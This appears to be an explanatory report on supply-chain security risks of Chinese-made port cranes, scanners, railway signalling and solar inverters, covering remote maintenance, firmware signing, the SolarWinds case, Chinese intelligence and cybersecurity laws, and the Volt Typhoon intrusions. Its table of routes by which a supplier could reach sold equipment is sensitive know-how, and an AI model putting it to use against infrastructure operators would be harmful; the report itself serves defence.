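# Security risks of Chinese-made cranes, scanners and control systems in ports, airports, railways and power grids

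## What the equipment is and how it is connected

Ports, airports, railways and power grids use computer-controlled machinery. Engineers call the computers and networks that control it operational technology, to distinguish them from the information technology used in offices. Chinese companies, some of them state-owned, make much of this equipment. Manufacturers often service and update their machines over a network long after the sale. Security officials in North America and Europe worry that a manufacturer, or a government with power over it, might use this access to copy sensitive data, interfere with the machines or shut them down.

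That worry combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is about capability, or what a supplier could do with its access. The second is about events, or what inspectors and investigators have found, since a machine can be easy to interfere with even if no one has done so. The third is about intent, which officials mostly infer from a supplier's ownership, its home country's laws and that country's conduct elsewhere.

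Four kinds of equipment come up most often. Ship-to-shore cranes are large quayside cranes that move containers between ship and land. According to U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command (2025), one weighs nearly 2,000 tons and can lift containers of up to 100 tons. Detection equipment is the European Union's term for X-ray and other scanners, radiation monitors and similar devices that screen people, bags and cargo. Railway signalling keeps trains apart. Its core is the interlocking, a safety system that stops anyone from setting signals and points for conflicting train movements. Inverters convert direct current from solar panels or batteries into alternating current for the grid. A "smart" inverter also manages the flow of surplus power to the local grid, according to *Cybersecurity for Smart Inverters*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

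### From the sensor to the cloud

These machines look different but share a basic control loop. A sensor measures something physical, such as a position, a voltage or a temperature. A controller compares the reading with a target and sends a command to an actuator, which may be a motor, a valve or a circuit breaker. The actuator changes what the sensor measures, and the loop repeats. NIST's 2023 guide to operational technology security gives cycle times ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

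A crane's anti-sway feature is an example of a control loop. A container hanging from cables swings like a pendulum, and drivers of older cranes have to learn to counter the swing as they lower the container. On a modern crane, the controller automatically moves the cabin to cancel the swing, so a novice can move as many containers per hour as a veteran.

The controller on a crane is usually a programmable logic controller, a rugged computer that reads sensors and switches motors, brakes, valves or breakers. Technicians load it with a program for that particular machine, so even identical controllers in identical cranes have slightly different settings. The program runs on top of firmware, the software stored in a device to operate its hardware. An update can usually replace firmware. Cameras, motor drives and modems have it too. The device's maker normally writes the firmware, and the owner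 can seldom read it.

The operator's computer sits one level above the controller in the control system, and people use it to watch the process and change its targets. Cranes have screens in the cabin and typically at least two monitoring computers, one in the cabin and one in the equipment room at the top. According to the Coast Guard's specialists, these computers serve mainly for monitoring, but technicians also use them to read and program the controllers. An attacker who takes over one of these fairly ordinary computers may therefore be able to reach the motors through the controllers.

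The site network connects the machines to each other and to the operator's business systems. A container terminal plans its moves in software called a terminal operating system. Christerson, who manages crane products at the Swiss-Swedish engineering company ABB, writes in *Modern interface between the TOS and the Crane Control System* that fully automatic cranes must receive work orders directly from this software. Railways connect their equipment in a similar way over longer distances. In an example from NIST, a control centre regularly queries each stretch of line for the state of its trains, signals, traction power and ticket machines, and can stop a train short of a flooded section. The interlocking works below this level and should block any unsafe command from the control centre. Designers traditionally kept safety systems physically separate from ordinary controls so that they could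 provide this protection independently, though NIST notes that some modern safety systems exchange data with those controls.

Most customs administrations in the EU still run their scanners mainly as stand-alone machines, while large ports and airports have gone much further in connecting theirs to wider systems, according to *EU Coordinated Risk Assessment Detection Equipment* (2026). The report comes from the NIS Cooperation Group, through which member states coordinate on network security. The group rated an attack as more likely where the equipment is interconnected, and it expects the impact of an attack to grow as the EU links customs systems through a planned central data hub.

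The outermost layer is the maker's cloud service, a set of remote computers, run by or for the maker, that receive data from the equipment over the internet and can send data back. Many cranes photograph the number on each passing container and typically send the images to an outside vendor, commonly ABB, whose computers read the number and return it as text. The Coast Guard found that ABB's version of this feature on cranes from ZPMC, a Chinese state-owned builder, had no option to read the numbers on site. So the cloud service behind a Chinese crane may belong to a European company, and a single crane may send data to several firms in several countries. In the standard design for internet-connected industrial equipment that NIST describes, the cloud layer can also send commands to the machines.

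| Layer | Ship-to-shore crane | Scanner | Railway signalling | Solar inverter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and actuators | Position and load sensors; hoist motors | X-ray detectors; conveyor belt | Train detectors; signals and points | Current and voltage sensors; power switches |
| Controller | Programmable logic controllers | Programmable logic controller or built-in computer | Interlocking | Built-in processor |
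| Operator's computer | Cabin screens, monitoring stations | Workstation that displays the image | Control-centre consoles | Owner's app or installer's screen |
| Site network | Terminal network | Airport or customs network, if any | Links between control centre and trackside | Home, business or power-plant network |
| Maker's cloud service | Container-number reading, diagnostics | Remote diagnostics, if allowed | Remote maintenance, if allowed | Monitoring and updates |

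Makers call such equipment "AI-enabled" when it contains or connects to a model trained on data to predict, classify or recommend, such as one that marks suspicious shapes in X-ray images. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners, states that the models closest to the machinery are typically predictive ones rather than chatbots. It adds that some devices may need an internet connection for their AI to work.

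### Why it differs from office computing

Offices replace their computers every three to five years, while NIST puts the usual life of operational technology at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer. Crane drives can be older still. *Competitive container handling using modernized cranes*, a 2021 paper from the German engineering company Siemens, gives the age of obsolete drive systems still in service as 10 to 30 years. A crane's steel outlasts its electronics, so a terminal can fit new drives to an old crane. Whether it chooses a crane or just new drives, the terminal will be using the supplier's software for a long time.

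Over those years the software ages, and updating it is hard. Restarting a controller may stop a production line or a berth, so operators plan outages days or weeks ahead, and both the vendor and the user need to test a change before it is installed. Some equipment runs on operating systems whose makers no longer issue security fixes. Adding protection later is also difficult, because older devices may lack the memory for it and some service agreements forbid third-party security software. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre with agencies from six other countries, advises operators to treat obsolete products as untrusted, since they raise the risk that even unskilled attackers will cause severe incidents. The centre uses the term "self-established obsolescence" for cases where a fix exists but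 the operator leaves the device as it is because it cannot accept the interruption.

An office generally puts the secrecy and accuracy of its data first. In operational technology, where failures can cause physical harm, safety comes first, then the integrity and availability of the system, and then secrecy. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. Locking a user out after three wrong passwords is sensible on a payroll system but dangerous on a console that someone needs to stop a moving load.

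Failures can also spread. NIST describes a hypothetical case in which a power company loses the microwave links that carry its control signals. That loss takes a large generator offline, though nobody has attacked it, and cuts power to a substation. The resulting imbalance causes a blackout over a wide area, which stops the water plants and pipelines that need electricity.

Early operational technology mattered less to outsiders because it used specialised hardware and its makers' own protocols, with little connection to other systems. Cheap standard networking and ordinary operating systems have since replaced much of that specialised technology. Heavy machinery is now exposed in something like the way an office network is, but it is still maintained on a schedule meant for machinery rather than computers.

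### Why makers offer the connection and operators accept it

There are good commercial reasons to connect a machine to its maker. Siemens sells a system that links the computers on every crane in a terminal to one server. It lists benefits including faster fault-finding, condition monitoring, remote services, online help and a replay function that shows what the crane was doing at a given moment. Such a record can also help in warranty disputes by showing whether a part was defective or badly treated. ABB's *Crane applications built into the drives provide OEMs and users with market-ready control solutions* describes remote supervision of cranes as a growing trend.

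Predictive maintenance software compares current readings with past ones and estimates when a part will fail, so that the operator can replace it first. CISA's guidance gives the example of a fictional operator that wants 30 days' warning of a generator failure and hopes to cut downtime by 25%. Such forecasts require historical sensor readings and maintenance records, and a maker with machines at many sites has more of both than any single customer. CISA warns that operational data may contain trade secrets and that operators may not want a vendor to train its models on that data.

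Operators have their own reasons to agree. Ron Fabela, an adviser to the industrial security firm Xona, says in Dark Reading's *Concerns Over Supply Chain Attacks on US Seaports Grow* that buyers of this equipment do not want to maintain it themselves and want "someone on the hook" if it goes wrong. Slides on the *Security Technology Integrated Program* list remote diagnostics, less downtime and fewer repeat maintenance visits as aims of the US airport scanner network.

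According to the Coast Guard, crane technicians often do the routine maintenance on a crane's computers, but they seldom have training in computer administration and so ask the vendor for remote help. The equipment is at the top of a structure as tall as a 20-storey building, possibly miles from the office, and the lift is small, slow and sometimes inaccessible while the crane is working. To avoid the climb, some technicians install their own remote access. These connections do not depend on the maker's nationality, so replacing a Chinese crane with a Japanese or Finnish one would not remove them.

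Operators may come to depend on a connection that was added for convenience. The NCSC therefore wants them to ask, before approving a connection, whether it will make the system reliant on outside services and harder to isolate in an emergency, and whether staff could keep working manually if the connection failed.

### Data theft, disruption and denial of service

Data theft means copying information without the owner's permission. For example, an intruder with access to a crane's container-reading system could learn what a port holds and how it operates. The crane would keep working normally, so people on the quay might not notice.

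Disruption means that the equipment keeps running but works incorrectly. For example, if someone alters a baggage scanner's detection settings, the belt still moves, but staff let through bags that the scanner should have flagged. NIST warns that an intruder who changes how an inverter manages the flow of power can harm both the building and the local grid. Attackers may also send false readings to the operator's screen to hide a change or to provoke staff into a harmful response.

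Denial of service means that nobody can use the equipment. For example, a crane that stops responding to the controls in its cabin cannot unload the ship at the quay.

Definitions of denial of service vary. The NIS Cooperation Group includes both reduced performance and complete unavailability. Limiting the term to complete unavailability is more useful here, because staff notice within minutes when a crane stops working, whereas a scanner that misses one kind of object may keep missing it for months.

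The skill an attacker needs also varies. The Coast Guard assesses that a low-level criminal could lock a crane's ordinary computers with ransomware and cause significant economic disruption. Making the crane itself malfunction would take an advanced attacker with detailed knowledge of that model. Theft could help an attacker plan the other two harms, because the files that describe a controller's settings typically sit on those same ordinary computers.

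### Vulnerabilities, backdoors and dependency

A vulnerability is a flaw or careless setting that someone could exploit, such as a default password or a program that no longer receives fixes. Vulnerabilities exist in products from every country and don't imply bad intent.

A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal security, whether someone put it there deliberately or left it by accident. Remote access is a connection that lets someone off site read a machine's data, or change or control the machine. A maintenance account that provides remote access is not a backdoor if the manual describes it and the owner can switch it off, but it is one if it is unknown to the owner and not subject to the owner's password rules.

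Not everyone distinguishes vulnerabilities from backdoors. John Terrill, security chief at Phosphorus Cybersecurity, told Dark Reading that a known but unpatched vulnerability amounts to a backdoor. He has a point from the victim's perspective, since the intruder gets in either way. But a patch from the maker can fix an honest mistake, while an owner who suspects a deliberate backdoor has little reason to trust a patch from the same maker. Calling every old flaw a backdoor also implies intent, which the flaw alone does not prove. The NIS Cooperation Group uses "back door" in another sense, for the risk that an intruder will pass through a scanner to reach the more sensitive networks behind it.

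An operator depends on a supplier when it cannot run, repair or replace its equipment without that company. If the company goes bankrupt, falls under sanctions or obeys an order to stop deliveries, the machines will deteriorate as parts and updates stop coming, even if the software is secure and nobody attacks it. The NIS Cooperation Group ranks reliance on one or a few manufacturers among the highest risks for detection equipment, alongside tampering and malware. NIST observes that support for operational technology usually comes through a single vendor, so some dependency comes with every purchase, Chinese or not. Operators cannot detect this dependency by testing or remove it with a patch. Spare parts, second suppliers and staff who can work the machines by hand all help, but they cost money, and an operator without them will find it hard to refuse when the maker asks for remote access.

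## How a supplier can reach equipment after it is sold

Suppliers have seven main ways to reach a machine they have sold. They can also affect it without reaching it, by no longer sending what it needs. For each route, the table lists who holds the credentials (passwords, keys or passes), what that person could read or change, what evidence would remain and which safeguard would help most. It describes what access makes possible, not what any supplier has done.

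| Route | Who holds the credentials | What they could read or change | Trace | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts added or altered at the factory | The maker, which sets the first passwords | Anything connected to the part | An extra part, or firmware that differs from the approved copy | Inspection before the machine enters service |
| Another firm's parts, fitted at the maker's site | The component firm, and anyone there who knows its default passwords | The component's settings and firmware | Broken seals, altered firmware | The component firm checks or reinstalls firmware after delivery |
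| Undocumented modem | Whoever set up the modem and its mobile account | Anything on the same wiring or network | Nothing in the firewall's log; perhaps the mobile operator's records | Physical search and removal |
| Contracted remote maintenance | The supplier's technicians | Fault logs, settings, often programs | Session records, if the owner keeps them | The owner opens, watches and closes each session |
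| Visiting engineers | The engineer, with a service laptop and passwords | The same, plus the hardware | Visitor log; differences between files before and after | Escort, and checks on anything plugged in |
| Withheld spares, licences or updates | The supplier, which controls stock and licence keys | Nothing read; the machine degrades or stops | Unfilled orders, lapsed licences | Spare parts, a second source, permanent licences |
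| Signed firmware update | The maker, which holds the signing key | Everything the firmware controls | Version number and the signed file | The owner approves each update and tries it on one machine |
| Maker's cloud platform | The platform's administrators | Readings from every connected machine, and commands to it | Mostly logs on the maker's own servers | Let readings out, block commands coming in |

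### Hardware that arrives with the machine

A manufacturer can add or alter parts in its own factory without anyone's permission. The NIS Cooperation Group considers an attack more likely if the attacker has direct access to critical equipment during production or remote access to it afterwards. What an added part could do depends on what it is connected to. A radio attached to a temperature sensor can report temperatures, but one connected to the controllers' network might carry commands.

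An inspector with accurate drawings can spot an extra circuit board, but altered firmware isn't visible, so the inspector has to compare it with a copy known to be good, which the owner may not have. One EU country told the group that it had struggled to protect its scanners against backdoors because the equipment works as a "black box". The group concluded that the only remedy seemed to be giving the equipment little or no internet access. That would cut off outside commands but not stop a fault programmed to appear on a particular date.

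Large machines also contain other companies' electronics. A crane builder may buy drives and controllers from a European firm, then store and fit them in its own yard, where the European firm does not control who handles them. A port that chose the crane partly for its European controls may not realise this. The best safeguard is for the component firm's engineers to compare the firmware with the original or reinstall it once the crane is at the port.

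A device may accept updates from a company other than the one named on its case. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, 2022) gives the example of a company that sells another firm's product under its own name, with a few changes. The device carries identifiers for both companies and matches updates labelled for either one, so its owner needs to ask about both.

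A modem with its own mobile connection bypasses the site's firewall, which filters traffic between networks, so its traffic doesn't appear in the firewall's log. In a letter to the crane builder ZPMC, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party raised the issue of such modems on crane components at one American port and in another port's server room. A modem's presence shows that a path exists, but investigators would need the modem's memory or the mobile operator's records to show that someone used it. Satellite links are even harder to monitor, according to the NIS Cooperation Group. A radio survey can miss a device that seldom transmits, so a physical search is more reliable.

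### Maintenance by network and in person

The most ordinary route is contracted remote maintenance, in which the supplier's technicians log in, read the fault records and make any changes needed. The NIS Cooperation Group found that this is general practice among EU customs administrations, with few exceptions. At least one country reported having no access records, and only a few have their own staff supervise the work. Some experts said that not everyone with access had security clearance.

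The same experts told the group that maintenance always follows the "four-eyes" principle, under which a second person checks the work. But the group concluded that a great many customs administrations allow suppliers unsupervised remote access. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the person doing the work and the person checking it both work for the supplier.

The group thought intruders were unlikely to exploit missing access controls on a scanner, but thought it much more likely that someone with authorised access and bad intentions could do the same damage. A technician's job is to change settings, so a harmful change can look like routine work in the log. The owner can reduce the risk by opening the connection for each job, recording what happens and closing it afterwards. The record should be kept on a computer where the supplier cannot edit it.

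These are expert judgements, not counts of incidents. The group rated most of its 13 risks as unlikely, largely because most customs scanners still run as standalone systems. It also acknowledged that objective evidence was hard to gather.

Disconnected machines still need servicing, and the engineer brings a laptop or USB stick. The group considered it realistic that malware could arrive this way. Antivirus software on the scanner is one defence, but one country reported that Avira had caused serious disruption and temporary outages, and a scanner manufacturer reported the same problem. Operators can instead check the USB stick on a separate computer first, which will catch known malware but probably not a harmful change to the manufacturer's own program.

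An engineer can unknowingly bring in malware on a laptop that someone else infected earlier. Background checks address only the risk that the engineer intends harm. EU aviation rules require these checks for anyone with administrator rights or unsupervised access to critical security systems, while customs administrations' practices vary by country.

### Spares, licences and updates that do not arrive

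None of the 27 EU countries' customs administrations can repair and maintain its own detection equipment, according to the NIS Cooperation Group. They all rely on the manufacturer, which can therefore put a scanner out of service by withholding repairs or maintenance. Doing so requires no password and leaves no malware to detect. The customer will know that an order hasn't been filled, but may not know whether the reason is commercial or political.

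Shortages already happen without hostile intent. The group found many cases of customs administrations waiting a long time for scanners because hardware or software was unavailable. It also warned that a scanner may stay out of use for a long time if it needs an update that the manufacturer has not released.

In the manifest model that Moran and colleagues describe, a company can also set a time after which a device should no longer use a given update. They advise against setting one for the last version a company issues, because customers' software could then expire with nothing to replace it. A manufacturer could even program a machine to stop working after someone else repairs it. Researchers in Poland have accused a train maker of doing this, which the company denies.

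Withholding parts or licences usually takes effect slowly. A port with a good stock of spares may be able to run a crane for months after deliveries stop, which gives it time to find another source. It has much less time if the crane depends on a licence that must be renewed every month.

### From the signing key to the motor

Firmware updates are the hardest route to do without, because owners need them to fix security flaws. They also have the most elaborate protection. Suppose a company that makes the drive controlling a crane's hoist motor wants to correct how the drive slows a heavy load. The steps below follow two guides. *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021) describes how an update travels, and *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) explains the signature.

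1. A developer edits the source code, which is the version people can read. A build computer translates it into a firmware file for the drive.
2. The developer sends the file to the signer, who may work for the same company. The signer holds a private key, a secret number stored in protected hardware, and checks that the developer has authority to request a signature. A careful company makes two people approve.
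3. The signing system reduces the file to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature.
4. The company adds a manifest, a protected description that states which model the update is for and gives it a sequence number. It puts everything on a server.
5. Someone triggers the update, and the drive downloads it. The drive already holds a matching public key, usually one that the manufacturer chose. It calculates the hash again and uses the public key to check the signature. It also checks the model, and rejects a sequence number lower than the last one so that nobody can bring back an old, flawed version.
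6. The drive stores the new firmware and restarts. If it contains several processors, the main one may pass new firmware to the one that controls the motor.

The signature check has three inputs:

Verify(public key, firmware file, signature) = valid or invalid

None of these inputs specifies how the motor should behave, so a version that removes the hoist's speed limit would pass if the company signed it.

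Cooper and colleagues explain that a valid signature shows that nobody has modified the code since it was signed, and identifies who controlled the code at that time. This stops a stranger from sending firmware to the crane or altering a genuine update on its way there. But the identification depends on the company keeping its private key secret, because a thief with the key could produce equally valid signatures. Cooper and colleagues list theft of the key and the signing of malicious code as separate threats.

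The port's main concern is who can trigger the update. Moran and colleagues recommend that the firmware's author give it to the operator of the devices, who decides when to install it, rather than upload it and start the installation directly. They also note that manufacturers sometimes keep full control of the process. If the drive's maker writes the firmware, signs it and runs the server, any separation of duties exists only inside that company, and the port has to trust that it is followed.

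Signed updates leave good evidence if the port keeps a copy of each file, because investigators can later show that the harmful code carried the maker's signature. That might deter a supplier that wants to stay in business, but it would not deter an intruder acting in the supplier's name.

### SolarWinds and the trusted update

In 2020 intruders used genuine updates to Orion, a program that monitors and manages computer networks, to get into the networks of customers of its maker, the Texas company SolarWinds. According to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a review by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, the intruders had entered SolarWinds' own network as early as January 2019. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that SolarWinds dated the first compromise of its development systems to September 2019. The intruders first tested whether they could insert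 code without anyone noticing.

In February 2020, intruders inserted a backdoor into SolarWinds' Orion software. CrowdStrike, which helped SolarWinds investigate, describes the method in *SUNSPOT*. The intruders' tool waited until SolarWinds was building Orion, replaced one source file with an altered copy and then put the original back, so a developer who opened the file later would have seen nothing wrong. The swap came before signing, so SolarWinds put its own valid signature on the backdoored program and sent it out through the normal update process.

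Customers could download the affected updates from late March to early June. Once installed, the backdoor did nothing for about two weeks, then collected information and contacted the intruders' servers. A security company found the first evidence in November. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a compromised update but that the intruders had broken into fewer than 100. The victims included nine US federal agencies. The US government attributes the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Its main purpose was espionage, though GAO says the intruders had enough access to do far more destructive things.

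SolarWinds was also a victim and did not know what it was sending. In *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* (2021), its new chief executive told a Senate committee that the company's code-signing practices had "proven to be inadequate". The company planned to build each program on several independent systems, so that tampering on one of them would show up as a difference. This is a good defence against an intruder, but not against a supplier that puts harmful code into its own source, by choice or under orders, because every build would then contain the same code. Customers who doubt the supplier therefore need their own protection.

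Some of Orion's customers were protected because the backdoor worked only where Orion could reach the internet. Ramakrishna told the committee that Orion did not need internet access to operate, so customers could have blocked the connection and kept using the software. A crane or an inverter is harder to protect this way because harmful firmware could act on the machine without contacting anyone.

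The SolarWinds attack showed that intruders can hide malicious code in a supplier's validly signed updates. The supplier was American, the intruders were Russian, and they stole information from office networks rather than interfering with machinery, so the case is not evidence that a Chinese manufacturer has used its updates this way. It also suggests that buying from a friendly country is not enough, because intruders can use a friendly company's updates too.

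### One channel to many machines

A manufacturer can control many machines at once through its cloud platform. In the architecture that Moran and colleagues describe, a server can identify which devices are eligible for a new firmware version and notify all of them. The platform can also send everyday commands, such as stop, restart or reduce power. These commands don't require new firmware, so the firmware's signature does not protect against them. When the owner of a home inverter presses a button in an app, the command often goes to the manufacturer's server first and then back to the house.

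The danger is that machines can fail together. Suppose a terminal has four cranes, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of being out of service on a given day. If the faults are independent, the chance of losing all four at once is 1 in 100 million. Now suppose all four take commands from one server, and each day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone uses it to stop them. Losing all four is now about 10,000 times more likely, although each crane is almost exactly as reliable as before. These figures are invented, but the reasoning applies to any equipment with a shared connection. A spare crane helps when a motor breaks, but it gives little protection if the same server controls the spare.

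The NIS Cooperation Group calls this "mono dependency", meaning that many organisations rely on the same service, so a flaw in one component exposes all of them at the same time. Operators keep enough repair crews and spare parts for a few simultaneous faults, so both would run short if every port or airport needed them at once. In a power grid, one 5-kilowatt inverter switching off would go unnoticed outside the household, but switching off a million of them at full output would remove 5 gigawatts, as much as several large power stations supply.

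An attacker with access to a whole fleet can also choose how many targets to pursue. The SolarWinds intruders could have reached thousands of networks but pursued fewer than 100, which helped them stay hidden. An attacker who wanted disruption would instead act everywhere at once, before the first failures could warn the remaining operators.

Differences between machines limit what one command or update can do. The NIS Cooperation Group counts a mixture of hardware and software versions as a risk because it makes maintenance harder and can hide vulnerabilities, but the mixture also means that an update for one model may not install on another. Technicians adapt the controller's program to each crane, which gives cranes some protection, more than mass-produced inverters have. Variety protects least against someone switching a machine off, because that takes the least knowledge of the site.

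Operators can also keep a malicious update from reaching a whole fleet at once by updating one machine at a time and watching each before updating the next. Each trial has to be long, because one of less than two weeks would have missed the SolarWinds backdoor.

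## Why the supplier's country matters: Chinese law, state ownership and known hacking

Any maker that services cranes or inverters over a network has remote access to them, whatever its nationality. Governments that single out Chinese makers argue that the Chinese state can compel a company to use that access on its behalf, that it might want to in a crisis, and that the customer would get no warning.

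Ownership is the most direct form of control. The crane builder ZPMC and the scanner maker Nuctech both have state-owned shareholders, and a shareholder that can replace a company's managers can direct the company without using a law. But private companies make most Chinese inverters, so concerns about state ownership don't apply to them. A state owner would also lose money if its company were caught tampering with customers' machines, because foreign customers would stop buying from it. Critics therefore rely more on laws that bind every Chinese company.

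### The duty to help intelligence agencies

China's legislature adopted the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* in June 2017. Foreign critics quote Article 7 most. According to a translation read out in Canada's parliament and recorded by openparliament.ca, it requires every organisation and citizen to help the country's intelligence services "in accordance with [the] law" and to keep the secrets of intelligence work.

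The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* describes two further provisions. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies, acting within their authority, ask organisations and citizens for "necessary support, assistance, and cooperation". Article 16 lets their officers enter restricted places, question people, and read or collect files.

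These powers fit data theft better than sabotage. An intelligence officer could ask a crane maker for its maintenance files to learn how a foreign port had set up its cranes, and Article 16 would seem to cover the request. The law less clearly supports an order to stop the cranes, because it concerns intelligence work and none of these articles mentions disabling equipment. A government preparing for war would probably give the order anyway, but its power over the company would then come from something other than this law.

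Analysts disagreed from the start about how much the law changed. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called its obligations "ill-defined and open-ended" and worried that Beijing was moving from asking companies to help guard secrets to asking them to help collect secrets. *China's new intelligence law codifies espionage* (2017) described it as partly a catch-up measure that consolidated practices and structures other countries had built decades earlier. If that is right, the law mainly describes a power the state already had, and repealing it would not reassure anyone. Putting that power in writing still harmed China, according to The Cipher Brief's opinion article *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), which argues that Article 7 itself led other countries to scrutinise Chinese companies.

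The main limit in the text is the phrase "in accordance with law", and Article 8 also requires intelligence work to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. Lawyers for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, told US regulators in 2018 that Chinese law gave the government no authority to make a manufacturer plant backdoors. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied in 2019 that this reading missed the point, because a company in China has no realistic way to hold the party and the state to the text. His argument is persuasive about what a company could refuse, but it is not evidence of what the state has asked for. No one has published a case in which Chinese agencies used this law to make an equipment maker tamper with a customer's machines.

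Secrecy makes such a case hard to find. A company that had received an order would have to deny it, so a denial doesn't show that there was no order. The secrecy rules have also become vaguer. The Swedish National China Centre (2025) describes an added category of "work secrets", which covers information that isn't a state secret but might have "harmful effects" if it leaked. An employee who isn't sure what the category includes has good reason to say nothing to a foreign customer.

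### Data and software flaws

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, for the first time since adopting it in 2016, and the new version took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026), the amendment raises fines, adds state support for artificial intelligence and extends the law's effect outside China. That extension is aimed at foreigners who endanger Chinese networks and does not protect foreign customers of Chinese companies.

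Article 30 of China's amended cybersecurity law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and national security agencies when those agencies lawfully protect national security or investigate crimes, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The law counts the owners and managers of networks as operators, so a manufacturer that runs its cloud platform on servers in China would almost certainly qualify. If those servers hold readings from foreign cranes or inverters, the agencies have a legal way to obtain those readings.

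Article 24 of China's Cybersecurity Law bans suppliers of network products from installing malicious programs. Fines reach 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) if a violation causes a critical system to lose its main functions. On paper, the ban covers a backdoor that a Chinese manufacturer plants in a Chinese port's crane, but it offers much less protection to a port in Rotterdam or Los Angeles because Article 2 limits the law to networks within China.

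The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, matters mainly for investigations after an incident. Article 36 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies unless Chinese authorities approve. If a fleet of inverters shut down and the only logs were on the maker's servers in China, police elsewhere might need Beijing's permission to see them. Article 35 requires companies to cooperate when security agencies collect data under a strict approval procedure, a duty that critics sometimes attribute to Article 36.

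These Chinese laws also create risks when the maker is not Chinese. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023), not the British agency with the same initials, warned American businesses that the laws give Beijing wider legal grounds to access data that US firms hold in China, and may compel those firms' Chinese employees to assist with intelligence work. A European controls maker with engineers in Shanghai therefore carries some of the same risk as a Chinese one.

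Rules on software flaws reach foreign firms in the same way. Article 24 requires suppliers to report flaws to the authorities promptly, and a rule that three Chinese agencies issued in July 2021 gives suppliers of network products in China 48 hours after learning of a flaw to report it to the industry ministry. The rule also restricts publishing details before a fix is ready and passing them to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

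Customers benefit if the rule makes suppliers fix flaws faster, and keeping details private until a patch exists is normal practice everywhere. The risk is that a crane controller may stay unpatched for months because the port cannot take the berth out of service, while Chinese officials would know about a weakness that the port may not have heard of. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that flaw reports sent to the ministry reach the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. EU law sets a shorter deadline of 24 hours, but only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so officials learn of far fewer flaws that attackers don't already know about.

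This could happen even if the supplier is loyal to its customers. The company could report an accidental software flaw to the government, as the law requires, and work hard on a patch while someone elsewhere in the government used the report to exploit the flaw.

### The dispute over Article 35

The US House committees that investigated port cranes went further, claiming that Article 35 of the Cybersecurity Law gives the Chinese state its suppliers' source code. Nextgov's *Chinese-made cargo equipment enables cyber, espionage risks in US ports* (2024) quotes their report on ABB, whose controls are used in many ZPMC cranes. ABB had repeatedly told the committees that it shared no software or code with China. The committees replied, with evident disbelief, that ABB must have found a way around laws that "mandate source-code sharing" as a condition of doing business in China.

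The old Article 35 became Article 37 in the 2026 renumbering. In CSET's translation, it requires operators of China's critical infrastructure to go through a national security review when they buy network products or services that may affect national security. It does not mention source code. An operator that uses a product that has not been reviewed or has failed the review faces a fine of one to ten times the purchase price. The requirement does not cover a crane that ZPMC builds for an American port, because the buyer is not an operator in China.

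The committees have some reason to worry. The rules for these reviews let officials ask for other materials they consider necessary, and before the law took effect, foreign technology companies feared that these would include source code. Reviewers may sometimes have asked for code, and a supplier keen on a large contract may have agreed. But the committees would need evidence of such requests in practice from suppliers or reviewers. The article itself doesn't impose a general duty to hand over code, so ABB could be telling the truth without having circumvented anything.

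If a supplier shared its source code, whoever received it could search it for flaws much more easily, but would not automatically control the supplier's machines. An attacker would still need the maker's private signing key to send a crane a false update, and a working connection and a password to log in.

Under its review rules, China screens foreign suppliers for much the same dangers that Western governments see in Chinese ones. Suppliers must promise not to use their products to take illegal control of a customer's equipment and not to cut off supplies without good reason. Officials must also consider whether politics, diplomacy or trade could interrupt deliveries.

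### Volt Typhoon

Laws can show that a government has power over a supplier, but evidence that the government wants to disrupt foreign infrastructure has to come from its conduct. The main evidence is the activity of a hacking group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon and that the US and its allies attribute to the Chinese state.

Microsoft and the cyber agencies of five English-speaking countries exposed the group on 24 May 2023. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the group's first known intrusions, in Guam and on the US mainland, to mid-2021. Microsoft had only medium confidence at the time that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

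By February 2024 US agencies had high confidence in a broader version of that judgement. Their advisory, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, describes pre-positioning, or gaining and keeping access to a system to disrupt it later. The agencies had confirmed intrusions at communications, energy, transport and water organisations. In some networks the intruders had kept access for at least five years, which would put their arrival around 2019, before the date Bamber and Shelley give.

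The agencies inferred the purpose from how the intruders behaved. They did very little except study the network, collect fresh passwords (in one case probably three times over four years) and look for ways to get from office computers to operational technology. In one confirmed case they reached a control system and could have moved to a second. The advisory does not report that they disrupted any machinery, so the judgement about sabotage is about what they were preparing to do.

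The hackers usually got in through flaws in internet-facing equipment from Fortinet, Ivanti, Netgear, Citrix and Cisco, all American companies. In one case they probably got in through a Fortinet firewall that its owner had not patched. To hide their location, they routed their traffic through hijacked home and small-office routers, mostly old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security fixes.

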